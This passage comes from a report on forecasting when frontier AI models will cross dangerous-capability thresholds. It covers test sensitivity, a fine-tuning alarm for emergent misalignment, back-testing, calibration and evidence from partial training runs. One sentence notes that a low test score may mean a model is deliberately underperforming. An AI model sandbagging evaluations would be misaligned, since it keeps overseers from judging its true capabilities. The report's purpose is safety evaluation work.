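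Tests can also be late to detect that a model has crossed a danger threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and AI systems that move up one level per period. In the paper's illustration, sensitive tests detect the crossing half a period late on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive detect it 1.5 periods late on average and miss it just under 10 per cent of the time. If there are hardly any tests for dangers above level 6, the less sensitive tests miss the crossing 40 per cent of the time. A developer that waits for test results therefore needs tests for dangers well above its threshold as well as below it.

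An alarm can be accurate and still give no lead time. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm that detects when fine-tuning starts to make a model misbehave, with a false-positive rate of 2 per cent. In the 24 runs that allowed a comparison, the alarm came before the misbehaviour began in 4, at the same time in 16 and afterwards in 4, so the median lead time was zero. A developer could use such an alarm to decide when to stop a run, but not to prepare before the run starts.

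### How to judge a forecasting method

Before the run, a developer should register a forecast that names the model configuration, the test, the predicted range and the date by which the result will be known. Without a date, a forecast such as "this model will eventually cross the threshold" can never be proved wrong. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about warnings of tipping points in other complex systems, and recommends finite time horizons so that people can check the predictions.

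The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators often discover flaws in a new test only when they run it, so registering a fixed plan can commit them to a bad method. The solution is probably to let them change the plan but keep the original on record.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author study, Howe (2026) trained 30 very small models that could learn to copy repeated sequences, and forecast when each would acquire the ability. The forecast relied on an internal warning sign, the formation of a component that attends to the previous token. Howe had registered a plan to compare forecasting methods only by how well they ranked the models from earliest to latest. By that measure, a simple rule based on training loss did just as well as the internal sign. But the internal sign gave a median of 975 training steps' notice, while the loss rule gave 50. Howe reported that ranking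 alone had been the wrong measure and added lead time to the comparison.

Howe also trained 15 models that couldn't acquire the ability and found no false alarms among them. In a second artificial language, designed to make the warning sign useful for something else, all ten models that couldn't learn to copy produced false alarms. Howe eliminated these by also requiring a change in the model's behaviour at the same time. A frontier developer can't easily measure its false-alarm rate this way because it usually has only one run of each kind and no equivalent model known to lack the ability.

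A back-test should hold out the largest models and extrapolate as far as the real forecast does. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP and has results from smaller runs of up to 10^24. It could hold out every result above 10^22 and use the rest to predict the score at 10^24, which is also a hundredfold extrapolation. A small error over a shorter extrapolation, such as sevenfold, is weak evidence of accuracy over a hundredfold one. Holding out models at random would be a much easier test, because the method could interpolate between smaller and larger ones.

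The method should also beat a simple rule, such as the last score plus the recent trend. If the developer's last two models scored 25 and 35 per cent, the simple rule predicts 45, the same as the forecast in the example. The forecast is worth its cost only if the method has usually been more accurate. One way to measure this is

skill = 1 − (method's mean squared error / simple rule's mean squared error)

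If the method's typical error is 10 points and the simple rule's is 12, the method's skill is 1 − 10²/12², or 0.31. If the simple rule's error is only 9 points, the method's skill is −0.23, and the developer would do better using the simple rule.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) uses an even simpler baseline for forecasting loss, which assumes that the target model will be no better than the best small one. This baseline is easy to beat for a frontier model because the developer already expects it to outperform smaller models.

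Finally, the ranges should contain the outcomes as often as the forecaster claims. Checking this takes many forecasts. A method whose 80 per cent ranges contain only half of the outcomes still has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four out of five right, but a chance below 1 per cent of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. Forecasts for twenty tests of one model aren't independent, though, because one improvement in post-training could push all the scores above their ranges. The ranges should also be narrow enough to be useful, since a range from 0 to 100 per cent always contains the outcome.

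Howe's ranges, which were meant to contain 90 per cent of outcomes, contained all 15 in the original experiment, then 10 out of 10 and 9 out of 10 in tests on new configurations. But changing the learning rate or batch size altered the amount of notice by a factor of about 2.3, which would have made the ranges wrong. A developer therefore has to recheck its ranges after a major change in training recipe, even if they have been reliable until then.

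### Buying better evidence with part of the run

A developer that can't forecast accurately enough before the run can use part of the compute and test the partly trained model. Testing later gives better evidence but leaves less lead time and less compute to save by stopping the run.

| Evidence | Compute already used | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Small models trained beforehand | Roughly 1 to 3% of pretraining in the OLMo 2 example | Later changes to the recipe, or progress hidden by scores of zero |
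| Forecasts of benchmark scores from an early part of the run | 6 to 20% of pretraining in published tests | The effect of later post-training and tools |
| Forecasts of loss from an early part of the run | 10 to 40% of pretraining | Which abilities come with the final loss |
| Small reinforcement-learning (RL) runs on the finished base model | All of pretraining and a small share of RL | Whether a longer run or different recipe will do much better |
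| The first part of the large RL run | All of pretraining and 36 to 50% of RL in published tests | Abilities outside the measured tasks |

Loss is the easiest quantity to forecast from a partial run. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* finds that final loss is often predictable if forecasters discard roughly the first 10 per cent of checkpoints. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) predicts later loss from the first 10 to 40 per cent of a run, with a mean squared error always below 0.01. That limit allows a typical error of nearly 0.1, which is more than the drop in loss that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts from increasing Chinchilla's compute tenfold. The actual errors may be much smaller, but the limit alone doesn't show that the method is precise enough for a safety decision.

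Predicting a specific behaviour is harder. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which passages of training text a 12-billion-parameter model would memorise. After about 16 per cent of training, 92 per cent of the passages the model had memorised were ones the finished model also memorised, but these made up only half of the finished model's total. After about 86 per cent of training, that share had risen from half to 92 per cent.

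Smaller models had the same weakness. A fully trained model with 1.4 billion parameters, which used about 12 per cent of the larger model's compute, identified 55 per cent of the passages. So stopping the large run early gave no better warning than fully training a small model with similar compute.

Memorisation isn't a dangerous capability in the usual sense, but the same asymmetry probably applies to hacking. If a partly trained model can already write an exploit, the developer has good reason to expect that the finished one will too, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the finished one will also fail. Biderman and colleagues care most about misses because a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, whereas a miss leads the developer to pay for a full model with the unwanted behaviour.

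A developer could learn more by fine-tuning the partly trained model before testing it. But the Frontier Model Forum says nobody can yet reliably translate a benchmark gain into real-world capability. It considers an unusual jump a good reason to investigate, and says an unexpectedly low score may also deserve investigation because the test could be faulty or the model could be underperforming on purpose.

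Signs inside a model might give earlier warning than tests of its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites small-scale studies in which models developed the mechanism for recalling facts before they learned the facts, and attended to sentence structure before their grammatical ability jumped. It also notes that some training runs develop quite differently from others, so a forecast from a single run is uncertain.

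In Howe's experiments, the internal sign typically appeared 84 per cent of the way through the training that led up to the ability. If the same fraction held for a dangerous ability that appeared on day 60 of the 90-day run, the developer would get its warning around day 51, nine days before the ability appeared. By then it would have used more than half of the pretraining compute. Nobody has shown that the fraction holds for frontier models, and most dangerous capabilities have no known internal precursor.

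Small RL runs show how the base model responds to post-training, but they can inform only the decision to start the large RL run. They can also miss an ability that the base model shows very rarely, because a short run may produce too few successes to learn from, while a much longer run could produce enough.
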